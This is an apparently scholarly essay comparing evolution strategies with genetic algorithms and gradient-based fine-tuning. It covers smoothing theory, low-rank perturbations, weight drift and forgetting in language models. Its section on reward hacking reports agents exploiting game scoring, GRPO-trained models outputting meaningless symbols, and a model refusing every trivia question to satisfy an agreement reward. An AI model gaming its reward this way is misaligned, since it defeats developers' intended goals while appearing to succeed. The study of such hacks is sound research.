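In 2017 many researchers expected a simple GA to fail on networks with millions of weights. Such and colleagues tested theirs on 13 Atari games, using a billion frames per game, as OpenAI had for ES. The GA beat the published ES scores on six games and lost on seven, with wide gaps in both directions. On *Frostbite* the GA scored 4,536 and ES 370, while on *Atlantis* the GA scored 76,273 and ES 1,267,410. When the team ran the GA six times as long, it beat ES on eight of the 13 games.

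Chance was enough to do well at some of these games. Random search, which only generates random networks and keeps the best, also beat ES on three of them, including *Frostbite*. On *Skiing*, the GA outscored ES in its first generation, before any selection. But the GA did better than random search on all 13 games, and significantly better on nine, so selection over many generations did improve the results.

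On the simulated humanoid, the GA took about 15 times as long as ES, and the policy it evolved walked slightly worse. This surprised Such and colleagues, who left the cause to later research.

They described ES as following a gradient and the GA as "truly gradient-free". That is what the programs compute, though with small enough mutations a mutating lineage also follows the gradient on average. A more concrete difference is that a successful mutant in the GA passes on its entire mutation, including the changes that did nothing for its score or slightly harmed it, whereas ES averages the noise of thousands of copies, so most of the useless changes cancel. This may partly explain why the GA that Lehman and colleagues trained on the same humanoid task needed mutations about nine times smaller than those of ES.

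Averaging also lets ES learn from failures. Salimans and colleagues thought it crucial that noise occasionally produces an improved network, but the language models of Dailey and colleagues kept improving even when noise produced none. A GA in that position would keep its existing best network.

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested another part of the contrast, whether low-scoring copies need to affect the update at all. It used a basic strategy from the 1970s. Each step makes 798 perturbed copies of θ, ranks them and discards all but the best 50. The new θ is a weighted average of those 50, in which the top copy counts for about 8% and the fiftieth for about 0.02%. The strategy doesn't use mirrored pairs or Adam.

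The team compared the older strategy with their own version of OpenAI's algorithm, written with OpenAI's help, on eight Atari games, using a network with 1.7 million weights. They trained each method three times per game and paired the runs by rank. After the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors, the older strategy was significantly better in nine of the 24 pairs, worse in seven and tied in eight. Scores varied so much between runs of the same method that the result is best read as a draw.

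So θ doesn't have to move away from bad copies for the search to work. The result is weaker evidence about reproduction, because the older strategy also merges its winners into a single point, so its copies have no separate descendants either. The GA tests this better because its lineages stay separate, and it performed about as well as ES on Atari and much worse on the humanoid. Neither experiment isolates one feature, since the methods also differed in their optimisers, mutation sizes or networks. Together they suggest that discarding the losers does little harm to performance, while keeping lineages separate can greatly reduce it on some tasks.

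Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found solutions that show how closely behaviour follows an externally set score. In the game *Q\*bert*, an agent trained with the older strategy learned to jump off the platform when an enemy was close behind. The enemy followed and died, and the points for killing it earned the agent an extra life, so the agent kept repeating the jump instead of finishing the level. In another run, the agent found a bug that gave it close to a million points.

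In a maze used by Such and colleagues, changing what the algorithm rewarded mattered more than changing how it reproduced. Heading straight for the goal led into a dead end, and both ES and the GA got stuck. The GA found the goal once it rewarded networks for going somewhere new instead of for getting closer. In a companion study, Uber's researchers also got ES past similar traps by rewarding novelty.

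### The reply that a marginal case is still a case

Defenders of the evolutionary reading can answer that a process should not have to involve living things to count as Darwinian. Grimmer writes that the Darwinian framework applies wherever there is inheritance, variation and "differential reproduction (or expansion, or persistence)", and that neural networks with continuous weights can meet these conditions.

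Dennett supports the general point with a thought experiment. Herb and Alice have their genomes sequenced, a computer shuffles the two sequences as sexual reproduction would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and puts it into an egg. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the child is theirs. So a computer doing the mixing in ES is no reason to deny that the copies are parents. Self-replicating programs are a more direct example, since they meet all of Lewontin's conditions without any biology.

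The reply can also draw on the graded account, according to which populations can be more or less Darwinian. ES could then be a poor example of a Darwinian population, with little competition, far too many parents and very crude inheritance. Dennett insists that such borderline cases are just as real as the paradigm cases.

But a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that one of these scales, H, the fidelity of heredity, cannot be at zero, because evolution can't start without some correlation between parents and offspring. For the copies in ES, H is zero, whatever their values on the other scales. The review also reports Godfrey-Smith's view that ideas spreading through a culture can form a Darwinian population if people copy them from one another, but no longer do so once people "combine too many sources of information" and process it too intelligently. An algorithm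 that averages 10,000 copies into one is an extreme case of such combining.

Dennett also accommodates marginal cases by letting persistence stand in for reproduction. Before there were replicators, he argues, some chemical cycles and membranes lasted longer or grew faster than others, and this probably prepared the way for life. He compares this to a university's student body, which persists from year to year, keeping some characteristics and changing others. θ also persists and changes, but selection can work on persistence only if some things outlast others. θ has no competitors, and the copies all last exactly one step.

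The best remaining defence of calling evolution strategies Darwinian is to look only at the cloud as a whole. After an update, the new copies are on average slightly closer to the old high scorers than to the old low scorers, which is how a population responds to selection. That is why Lande's equation fits, but by the same standard gradient training would count as evolution too.

Most of the differences between ES and natural selection are therefore differences of degree. Selection can still occur when a breeder's rule replaces the struggle for existence, when competition is weak, when an organism depends on outside machinery to reproduce, or when a child has more than two parents. Even the negative weights given to low scorers amount to weak selection if the learning rate is small enough.

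The lack of lineages is a difference in kind. In the GA, a mutation that arises in one network can be present in a hundred networks a few generations later and absent from the rest, because the networks carrying it had more offspring. In ES, a change in the weights exists either in one copy for a single step or in θ, and therefore in every copy, so it can never become more common in the population at the expense of an alternative. Dennett himself welcomes some limit of this sort, to keep a tolerant definition from becoming "pluralistic mush".

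A developer could add lineages to ES with a fairly small change. The papers that Stanley and Clune announced in 2017 include a version of ES that trains several networks at once and rewards them for behaving differently from one another. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say it gives more training to the promising ones. If the program also replaced the worst networks with copies of the best, the networks would vary, inherit their weights from particular parents and leave different numbers of descendants. Selection would then act between the networks, while ES would still update each one by estimating a gradient.

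## How small the perturbations must be for the two methods to coincide

In the finite-difference view, ES estimates the gradient of F, the network's own score, while in the smoothing view it estimates the gradient of J, the average score of the perturbed copies. The difference matters in practice only if σ is large enough for the two gradients to point in different directions. How large σ must be depends on the shape of the score and the number of weights.

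### Where the two gradients start to differ

The gradient of J at θ is the average of the gradients of F at all the copies, ∇J(θ) = E[∇F(θ + σε)]. With a single weight x, we can write the slope at a copy as a Taylor series, which uses only the derivatives of F at x:

F′(x + σε) = F′(x) + σε F″(x) + (σ²ε²/2) F‴(x) + …

The noise ε averages 0 and ε² averages 1, so the second derivative drops out of the average:

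J′(x) = F′(x) + (σ²/2) F‴(x) + …

A quadratic function has no third or higher derivatives, so its smoothed slope equals its true slope at any σ. For example, smoothing −(x − 3)² lowers the whole curve by σ² but does not change its slope. By contrast, for f(x) = x³ at x = 0, the true slope is 0 and the smoothed slope is 3σ².

With many weights, the same steps give

∇J(θ) ≈ ∇F(θ) + (σ²/2) ∇T(θ)

where T is again the sum of the second derivatives. The smoothing view treats T as a penalty on sharp peaks, but a penalty can steer the search only if it varies from place to place. The preference for robust weights that Lehman and colleagues attribute to smoothing therefore also depends on third and higher derivatives.

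### Why the number of weights matters

T adds up a contribution from every weight, so the extra term can be large even when σ is tiny. Consider a score with about a million weights:

F(w) = w₁ + ½ w₂ (w₃² + w₄² + … + w_d²)

When all the weights are zero, the true gradient has length 1 and points along w₁. Changing w₂ has no effect on the score there, because the bracket is zero. But in a perturbed copy, the bracket contains about a million squared noise terms that average σ² each, so raising w₂ improves nearly every copy. J therefore has a slope of 1 along w₁ and about σ²d/2 along w₂.

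With σ = 0.0001, the slope along w₂ is 0.005 and the two gradients almost coincide. With σ = 0.001 it is 0.5, and they are 27 degrees apart. With σ = 0.01 it is 50, and they are nearly at right angles. Even at σ = 0.01, each weight moves by only about 0.01, but the distance between the copies and the original network is about σ√d, which is 0.1, 1 and 10 for the three values of σ.

### The three regimes

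Sarkar and colleagues generalize this to theorems about networks of increasing size, where σ can depend on d. They make three main assumptions.

1. Within some fixed distance of the current weights, the score has a gradient that changes gradually. Further away, the score may jump.
2. The score and its gradient grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the weight vector.
3. The length of the weight vector and the length of the gradient do not increase with d. Individual weights must then have a typical size of about 1/√d, which some common ways of initialising a network provide.

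If σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, the copies gather in a region where the gradient hardly changes, and the gap between ∇J and ∇F disappears. If the gradient changes at a bounded rate, the gap shrinks at least in proportion to σ√d, and no better rate is possible without further assumptions. For cubic functions with bounded coefficients, like the example above, the gap is proportional to σ²d. Sarkar and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

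- **Convergence**, when σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The ES update approaches the ordinary gradient step.
- **Critical**, when σ shrinks exactly in proportion to 1/√d. The second derivatives still cancel, but third and higher odd derivatives can remain in the limit. In the example, the 27-degree error persists however many weights we add.
- **Divergence**, when σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d. For some smooth cubic functions with bounded coefficients, the ES gradient then grows without limit. This happens whenever the third-derivative terms don't cancel in the sum over the weights.

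Divergence here refers to the length of the gradient, and a training run in this regime need not become unstable. Sarkar and colleagues note that users tune the step size to keep training stable. Dailey and colleagues show that, in versions that standardise the scores, the length of a step depends almost entirely on the learning rate, d and n. Too large a σ would then produce a step in the wrong direction.

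Making the two methods coincide isn't always desirable. When a score changes in jumps, as a count of right answers does, the true gradient can be zero, so the perturbations must be large enough to change some answers.

The proof by Raisbeck and colleagues that ES and finite differences converge as d grows is consistent with these theorems, because their finite-difference method uses the same long perturbations as ES. In the example with σ = 0.01, that method would also estimate a steep slope along w₂. If σ stays fixed while d grows, the two methods' estimates become more alike, but both can move further from the gradient at θ.

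Raisbeck and colleagues also use the shape of the cloud to help explain the results on Lehman and colleagues' two-weight toy landscapes. With only two weights, the copies lie at many different distances from θ, whereas in a large network almost none lie close to it.

### Perturbation lengths in real runs

We can calculate σ√d for several of the runs described so far, and for one more. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, using ES at σ = 0.0015. The table also includes runs by Kaya and Hashemi on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

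| Run | Weights | σ | σ√d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | 3.3 million | 0.002 | 3.6 | 97% accuracy |
| Lehman and colleagues, humanoid | 167,000 | 0.02 | 8.2 | Walked competently |
| Kaya and Hashemi, GSM8K | 0.6 billion | 0.001 | 24 | Training reward of 0.27 |
| Kaya and Hashemi, GSM8K | 0.6 billion | 0.004 | 98 | Training reward near 0 |
| Kaya and Hashemi, GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 0.001 | 41 | Training reward of 0.96 |
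| Kaya and Hashemi, GSM8K | 1.7 billion | 0.004 | 165 | Training reward of 0.28 |
| Dailey and colleagues, Sudoku | 7 billion | 0.001 | 84 | Improved steadily |
| Hoy and colleagues, Countdown | 4 billion | 0.0015 | 95 | Accuracy rose from 20.5% to 78.6% |
| Kaya and Hashemi, GSM8K | 14 billion | 0.001 | 118 | 71% accuracy on test questions |

None of these lengths is small compared with 1. Users have also reduced σ more slowly than 1/√d. Between the humanoid and the 4-billion-weight model, √d rose by a factor of about 155 while σ fell by a factor of 13. If all these landscapes were equally curved, that trend would put ES in the divergence regime.

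But whether a length of 95 is large depends on the scale of the weights. If a programmer stores every weight of a network multiplied by ten and divides by ten before using it, σ must be ten times as large to disturb the network's behaviour as much as before. σ√d is then also ten times as large, although the unperturbed network behaves the same. Under the theorems' assumptions, the length of the weight vector does not grow with d, but trained networks need not satisfy this. If the 4 billion weights had a typical size of 0.02, for instance, their vector would have a length of about 1,265, and a perturbation of length 95 would be 7.5% as long.

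The results in the table also don't follow the perturbation length, σ√d. A length of 98 ruined training in the 0.6-billion-weight model, while lengths of 95 and 118 worked in larger models. On the same GSM8K task, a length of 165 did proportionally less damage to the 1.7-billion-weight model than 98 did to the smaller one. The failures don't show that ES had the wrong gradient, because training can also fail when the noise is so strong that almost every copy scores zero, leaving no differences between the scores to learn from.

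Whether the two methods coincide depends on the function's curvature as well as the size of the perturbations. If only 1,000 of the million weights appeared in the bracket of the example function, the false slope at σ = 0.01 would be 0.05 instead of 50, even though σ√d would be the same. Language models may be similar. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues found that the curvature of fine-tuning landscapes is low-dimensional and that a few directions account for most of the improvement in reward. The effective number of weights could then be far below 4 billion.

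Network size may also help the two methods coincide. Sarkar and colleagues cite results that curvature changes more slowly from place to place as networks get wider, typically in proportion to 1/√d or 1/d. A rate of 1/d would cancel the growth of σ²d, so the gap between the methods would depend only on σ. Those results describe idealised wide networks, and it is not known whether a fine-tuned language model behaves like one.

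The MNIST run is the clearest case in which perturbations much longer than 1 did no harm, since the slope at θ could still be estimated from copies of the network at a distance of 3.6. Its learning curve matched that of noisy SGD almost exactly, and the 3.9% correlation between the ES estimate and the exact gradient equals the prediction for a perfectly straight slope. An angle of 60 degrees between ∇J and ∇F would have roughly halved the correlation.

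### Why users don't simply make σ smaller

A smaller σ would bring the two gradients closer together, but it can make training worse. On Sudoku, Dailey and colleagues found that σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025 led to much less progress than σ = 0.001, even though the smaller perturbations produced more copies that outperformed the original model.

They explain this by moving along a single random direction and plotting the model's accuracy. The curve is jagged, with ups and downs over distances much shorter than a perturbation. Write s for the typical size of this jaggedness, g for the gradient and Q for the matrix of downward curvature. On a quadratic landscape without mirrored pairs, the correlation between a copy's score and how far its noise points uphill is

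|g| / √(|g|² + (σ²/2) tr(Q²) + s²/σ²)

where tr(Q²) is the sum of the squared curvatures over all directions. When σ is small, the last term is large and jaggedness hides the slope. When σ is large, the middle term takes over, because some directions curve down more than others and this also obscures the slope. The best compromise is

σ* = (2s²/tr(Q²))^(1/4)

Because σ* grows only with the square root of s, four times as much jaggedness justifies only twice the perturbation.

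The derivation assumes a quadratic landscape, where the average ES step points along the exact gradient at every σ. A large σ can therefore outperform a small one solely because its gradient estimate is less noisy. The Sudoku result doesn't show that ES benefits from climbing J instead of F, beyond the smoothing of fine jaggedness that it needs to find a useful slope.

### Low-rank perturbations

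Standard ES is expensive for large models because every copy needs its own noise for every weight. For one matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that is 16.8 million random numbers per copy, and the processor uses each of them for very little arithmetic. Sarkar and colleagues avoid most of this cost with EGGROLL, which builds the noise for an m × n matrix from two thin matrices of random numbers:

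E = ABᵀ/√r

A is an m × r matrix and B is an n × r matrix, where r is the rank. In practice r is often 1, which makes E a single column multiplied by a single row. The 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then needs only 8,192 random numbers. Each entry of E still has mean 0 and variance 1, and the typical length of a perturbation is still σ√d, but the entries are no longer independent.

The speed comes from how the network uses the perturbed matrix. For weights W and an input x,

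(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx)

All the copies share W, so the processor can compute the first part for all of them in one batch. The second part takes two small multiplications per copy. For models with billions of weights and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than standard ES, at up to 91% of the speed of running the model. The update adds up the noise of many copies, so it isn't restricted to low rank. For example, a thousand rank-one perturbations can produce an update of rank 1,000.

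In the from-scratch experiment mentioned earlier, Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL with 1,048,576 copies per step to train a small language model whose weights were all 8-bit integers. It reached a prediction error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. ES needed about 180 times as many processor hours. ES with only two copies per step did much worse on the same data.

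Sarkar and colleagues prove that EGGROLL approaches both standard ES and the true gradient as d grows, whatever the rank of the noise. This isn't obvious, since almost no matrix has rank one. The proof needs a stricter condition than standard ES does, which is that (σd)² multiplied by the rate at which curvature changes must go to zero. If that rate doesn't fall as networks grow, σ has to shrink faster than 1/d, while for standard ES, faster than 1/√d is enough. They also show that for a fixed network and σ, with a bounded score, the error due to low rank shrinks in proportion to 1/r.

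These limits don't cover EGGROLL at rank one on a particular network. Kaya and Hashemi address that case by proving that on any quadratic score, the average update equals the true gradient at every rank and every σ. As with Gaussian noise, a mirrored pair gives the exact slope along E. Multiplying that slope by E and averaging recovers the gradient as long as the entries of E are uncorrelated and have variance 1, even if they aren't independent.

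On other functions, ordinary smoothing adds a term that depends on third derivatives, and low rank adds another, proportional to σ²/r. The low-rank term need not be the gradient of any function, so EGGROLL doesn't always climb J or any other function. Kaya and Hashemi prove that only noise with the same distribution in every direction, such as Gaussian noise, avoids this problem on every function. They also construct a score from cosines of four weights, and its highest point remains a peak after smoothing. At σ = 1, rank-one EGGROLL moves away from this peak on average, while rank two moves towards it. The noise in this example is large enough to reach parts of the function that no quadratic approximates.

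The cost in sampling noise is much smaller. On a straight slope, the expected squared error of one mirrored pair is the squared length of the gradient times

mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r

Standard ES has only the first two terms. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank one, the last term is 16,386 and mn + 1 is about 16.8 million, so the variance is only 0.098% higher than in standard ES. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, it is 0.39% higher. In training runs, rank eight gave no reproducible advantage in reward over rank one and made each step 12–25% slower.

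Kaya and Hashemi also improved the estimate by dropping the mirrored copies. Their version, LOO-ROLL, compares each score with the average of the other copies' scores, so every evaluation can test a new direction. With the same number of evaluations, this roughly halved the squared error. In the same training time, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of a model with 8 billion weights from 65.9% to 80.0%.

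They also compared EGGROLL with exact gradients in two blocks of 16 × 16 weights from the 0.6-billion-weight model. The average over 8,192 mirrored pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.980 to 0.984 with the gradient from backpropagation, where 1 means the same direction. Sampling noise alone accounts for the shortfall from 1, because the variance formula predicts 0.981 at rank one and 0.984 at rank eight. They found no sign that the two gradients differ, but they perturbed only 256 weights at a time. At σ = 0.001, such a perturbation has a length of 0.016, compared with 24 when ES perturbs the whole model.

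### A measurement that would decide the question

The same comparison has not been made with noise in all the weights of a large model. Comparing the ES estimate itself with the exact gradient would not help, because with 4 billion weights and 10,000 mirrored pairs their correlation would be only about 0.16% even if the score were exactly linear in the weights. But ∇J is the average of ∇F over the perturbed copies, so backpropagation can estimate it far more accurately wherever the score has a gradient, as next-word prediction error does.

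To measure how far the two methods differ, a researcher would compute the exact gradient at θ + σε and at θ − σε, using the same data and σ as a real ES run, and average the two. The second-derivative terms cancel within each pair, leaving the gradient at θ plus the third-derivative terms that separate the gradient of J from that of F. The researcher would average over more pairs until the result settles, then measure the angle between it and the gradient at θ. The comparison should cover several stages of training, because the shape of the objective around θ changes.

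Dailey and colleagues observed such a change in their 7-billion-weight model, although they measured reward instead of gradients. They tested 300 perturbations at nine sizes, from σ = 0.0001 to σ = 0.002. Before fine-tuning, the average score hardly depended on perturbation size, and the spread of the scores grew roughly in proportion to it, as it would if reward changed linearly with the weights. Both patterns continued up to σ = 0.002, where σ√d is about 167. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, larger perturbations clearly lowered the average score, and after 500 steps the drop was steeper.

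They couldn't measure the gradient of the reward directly, so they also checked whether the same directions did well at different perturbation sizes. The scores at small and large σ were significantly correlated, though less so the further apart the sizes were. This suggests that large perturbations still carry information about the local slope. But curvature could produce some of the correlation, because a direction along which the reward curves down steeply scores badly at every size. Repeating the test with the difference in score within each mirrored pair would remove that effect, and scoring each copy on more problems would reduce the jaggedness at small σ.

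A measurement on one model still couldn't identify the regime, since the regimes describe what happens as d grows. The researcher would have to repeat the measurement across a family of models, for example from 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using the σ that works best for each. If the angle shrank as the models grew, that would suggest the convergence regime. If it settled at a fixed value, ES would be in the critical regime, where J and F stay distinct at any size.

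A large angle would support the smoothing view only if training still worked at that σ. Together, the two results would be evidence of ES succeeding where it doesn't approximate the true gradient. Raisbeck and colleagues found in 2019 that such evidence was missing.

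## Whether language models trained by evolution strategies differ from those trained by gradients

If ES is gradient descent with a lot of noise, the models it produces should differ from gradient-trained ones only in ways that noise can explain. Since 2025, several teams have trained the same language models on the same tasks with both ES and policy gradient methods, so we can test this prediction.

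The usual gradient-based alternative is GRPO. The model answers each question several times, picking each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, then makes the words of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. PPO is an older method that also limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

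### Accuracy

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. They trained seven models on 200 problems and tested them on 2,000 others. They scored the same number of answers for each method during training. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, with 30 answers per question for GRPO and 30 perturbed copies of the model for ES.

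| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES performed best with every model, even though the team used one set of settings for all the ES runs and picked the best of four sets for each PPO and GRPO run. In most cases, ES matched the final accuracy of the other methods after scoring less than a fifth as many answers.

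Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) got the opposite ranking in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared the same ES method with a different implementation of GRPO, using two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by no more than about 4 points.

The two studies differ mainly in their GRPO results. Both teams trained Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, and their ES results were close, at 16.8% and 15.2%. But GRPO reached 13.0% for Qiu and colleagues and 37.6% for Abdi and colleagues. With Qwen-2.5-1.5B, ES rose from 37.3% in the first study to 53.0% in the second, while GRPO rose from 14.8% to 56.4%. Some of the increase for Qwen probably comes from a change in how Abdi and colleagues formatted the prompts, and they also reported each run's peak accuracy. Even so, GRPO can probably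 do much better than it did in the first study.

The results of a third comparison fall between these two. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 100 steps, ES was slightly ahead of GRPO on three tasks and 6.8 points behind on chemistry. After 300 steps, it was ahead on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. But they estimate that ES used 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 steps and 11 times as much for 300.

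The amount of computation ES needs depends on the implementation. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a language model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown. The model reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. A faster method can train on more answers in that time, so the result doesn't show that ES learns more from each answer.

The two methods reach similar accuracy overall when both are well tuned. The smallest Qwen model may be an exception. GRPO can only reinforce good answers that the model already produces occasionally, and this model solved one problem in a thousand. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids this limitation because changing the weights can create a model that does produce good answers.

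### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give short answers, and report that the model hacked the reward when trained with GRPO but not with ES. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so a wrong answer of the right length received the full reward.

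They trained on two questions, "3 + 5" and whether penguins can fly if all birds can. They tested on eight others, such as the capital of France, and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. They also measured the KL divergence from the original model, which is zero if both models give words the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move apart. Developers often add a penalty on this divergence to GRPO to limit how much the model changes.

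With no penalty or a weak one, some GRPO runs learned to answer with short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. ES had no penalty, and none of its runs hacked the reward. Its higher-scoring setting reached a mean reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81. The best GRPO setting without hacking reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. Reward also varied less across seeds with ES, with standard deviations of 0.004 and 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

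Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GRPO samples every word at random, so it has many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward, which it then reinforces. ES makes its random choice once, in the weights, and each copy then always picks its most probable word. The second explanation relies on the smoothing view of Lehman and colleagues. A model that hacks the reward usually has few neighbours that score well, so the average score around it is low.

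This small experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The paper doesn't report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward, and it leaves those runs out of the averages. Varying σ would test the second explanation. If it is correct, hacking should become more common as σ decreases.

The second explanation also applies only to narrow hacks. If a hack still works after noise disturbs the weights, averaging over the perturbed copies does not discourage it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports a hack of this kind. The study used ES to teach models to recognise what they know. Each perturbed copy answered a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, said whether it knew the answer. When the reward counted only whether these two responses agreed, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, and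 its accuracy fell almost to zero.

A lower learning rate reduced the problem, but accuracy still dropped from 42.9% to 35.7%. Adding a reward for correct answers largely solved it. Refusing every question is a simple behavior that probably persists when the weights change slightly, while producing a particular string of symbols may not. ES may therefore make some kinds of reward hacking less likely, but developers still have to choose the reward carefully.

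### How far the weights move

The largest measured difference is in the weights. Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps per task, and ran GRPO without a KL penalty. After each task, they measured how far the weights had moved from the original model's.

| After training on | ES steps so far | Distance, ES | Random-walk prediction | Distance, GRPO | ES distance ÷ GRPO distance |
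|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 1.00 | 87 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.8 | 122.5 | 1.15 | 107 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 | 91 |
| Reading comprehension | 400 | 173.0 | 173.2 | 1.84 | 94 |

The prediction comes from a formula for the expected squared distance after T steps:

α²Td/N

Here N is the number of perturbed copies per step, and α and d are again the learning rate and the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula gives 7,500, whose square root is 86.6.

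This version of ES standardises the scores and moves the weights by α/N times the score-weighted sum of the noise vectors. Each noise vector has a squared length of about d, and in so many dimensions the vectors are almost at right angles to each other, so the squared lengths of the weighted vectors add up. The squares of the N standardised scores sum to N, so one step has a squared length of about (α²/N²) × N × d = α²d/N. Each step uses fresh noise and is therefore almost at right angles to the earlier ones, so the squared length of the total movement after T steps is about Tα²d/N.

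The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a run with random scores would move just as far. The length of an ES update therefore doesn't measure how much the model has learned. Hoy and colleagues describe the path as a signal that resembles gradient descent in the few directions that affect the task, plus a random walk in all the others. In 500-step runs, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen and 2.4% faster for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The main exceptions were the small layers that rescale signals inside the network, some of which moved much more than predicted and others much less.

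In the equations of Dailey and colleagues, the signal averages at most α per step, which adds up to at most 0.075 over 100 steps, out of a total distance of 87. Yet those steps raised accuracy on Countdown from 20.5% to about 75%.

Hoy and colleagues found that the ES and GRPO updates are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of around 0.0001. This low value can't show whether the useful parts of the two updates are alike, because the random walk would have kept the expected cosine below about 0.075/87, or 0.0009, even if the whole ES signal had pointed along the GRPO update.

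In a second test, Hoy and colleagues averaged the weights of the ES and GRPO models in different proportions and measured the accuracy of the mixtures. If the solutions lay on separate peaks, accuracy should drop between them. It did not, and some mixtures were more accurate than either original model. This fits their theory, because mixing mostly adds or removes random movement that has little effect on task performance.

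The random walk also spreads change over the whole network. After training on Countdown, 88% of the weights in the GRPO model had changed by no more than 0.00001, compared with 3.8% in the ES model. In an apparent exception, Park and colleagues obtained about 75% of the improvement in a model with 1.5 billion weights by applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes made by ES. The smallest half of the changes added almost nothing. Park and colleagues suggest that a specialised part of the network may be responsible.

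But a faint signal spread evenly over all the weights would produce a similar pattern. Where the signal and the noise push a weight the same way, the change is larger, so the largest changes contain a disproportionate share of the signal. For normally distributed changes, the largest 10% carry 44% of the signal and the largest 40% carry 87%, while the smallest half carry 7%. If performance levels off before the full signal is in place, 44% of the signal could well give 75% of the improvement.

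### The likeness to neutral drift

This random walk closely resembles neutral drift, the random change of traits that selection doesn't act on. In the standard theory of drift, the mean of a neutral trait changes each generation by a random amount with variance V/N, where V is the trait's heritable variance and N is the effective population size. For d independent traits with the same variance, the expected squared distance the means move in T generations is VTd/N. This is the formula for ES with V in place of α².

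Hoy and colleagues note that other researchers have seen similar random walks in the evolution of H3N2 influenza. They also cite the weights of networks trained with SGD as an example, so this likeness to biological evolution isn't unique to ES.

Drift also has a different source in ES than in a natural population, where some individuals leave more offspring by luck. In ES, it comes from noise in the 30 copies that doesn't average out. Standardising keeps this drift at full strength because it stretches the differences between the copies' scores to the usual size, even when they are due only to chance.

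### Forgetting

Drift in ES is neutral only with respect to the score, so it can damage abilities that the score doesn't test, and nothing in the training corrects the damage. Abdi and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown and periodically tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. ES had almost reached its best Countdown accuracy after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

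The random-walk formula explains this timing. Once the model has learned the task, the signal fades but the walk continues at the same rate. In both Abdi's and Hoy's experiments, the learning rate was half of σ. With that setting, after 4N steps (120 steps with 30 copies), the model has drifted as far from its starting point as a typical perturbed copy is from the model it was made from.

Abdi and colleagues used only one test of forgetting, on one model. Their GRPO runs also had a KL penalty to keep the model near the original, while their ES runs had nothing similar. Hoy and colleagues removed the penalty and still found a difference, though smaller than "catastrophic" suggests. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell 3.7 points with ES, from 77.5% to 73.8%, and rose 0.8 points with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost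 1.3.

ES was also worse at preserving accuracy on a task once training moved to others. Averaged over three runs with Qwen, accuracy on Countdown under ES fell from 74.5% after training on that task to 64.9% after training on the other three, while accuracy under GRPO rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with the Llama model, accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% under GRPO. ES caused much more forgetting with 300 training steps per task than with 100.

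These results seem to contradict Qiu and colleagues, who found that ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did. But they measured the change on eight short questions much like the training questions, and used it as a proxy for retained abilities. Hoy and colleagues also found that ES changed the model less on the task being trained. After training on Countdown, the median KL divergence on Countdown problems was 0.20 for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. But training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.31 with ES and only 0.01 with GRPO. So ES can disturb a model less on the task it is learning and more on other tasks, although the size of this effect varied a lot between runs.

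This kind of forgetting results partly from estimating the gradient with few copies. If a task needs a certain amount of useful movement, αT, the accompanying drift is proportional to 1/√(NT), where NT is the total number of copies scored. A developer could halve the drift by scoring four times as many copies, either by using more per step or by taking more steps at a lower learning rate.

### Why thirty copies are enough

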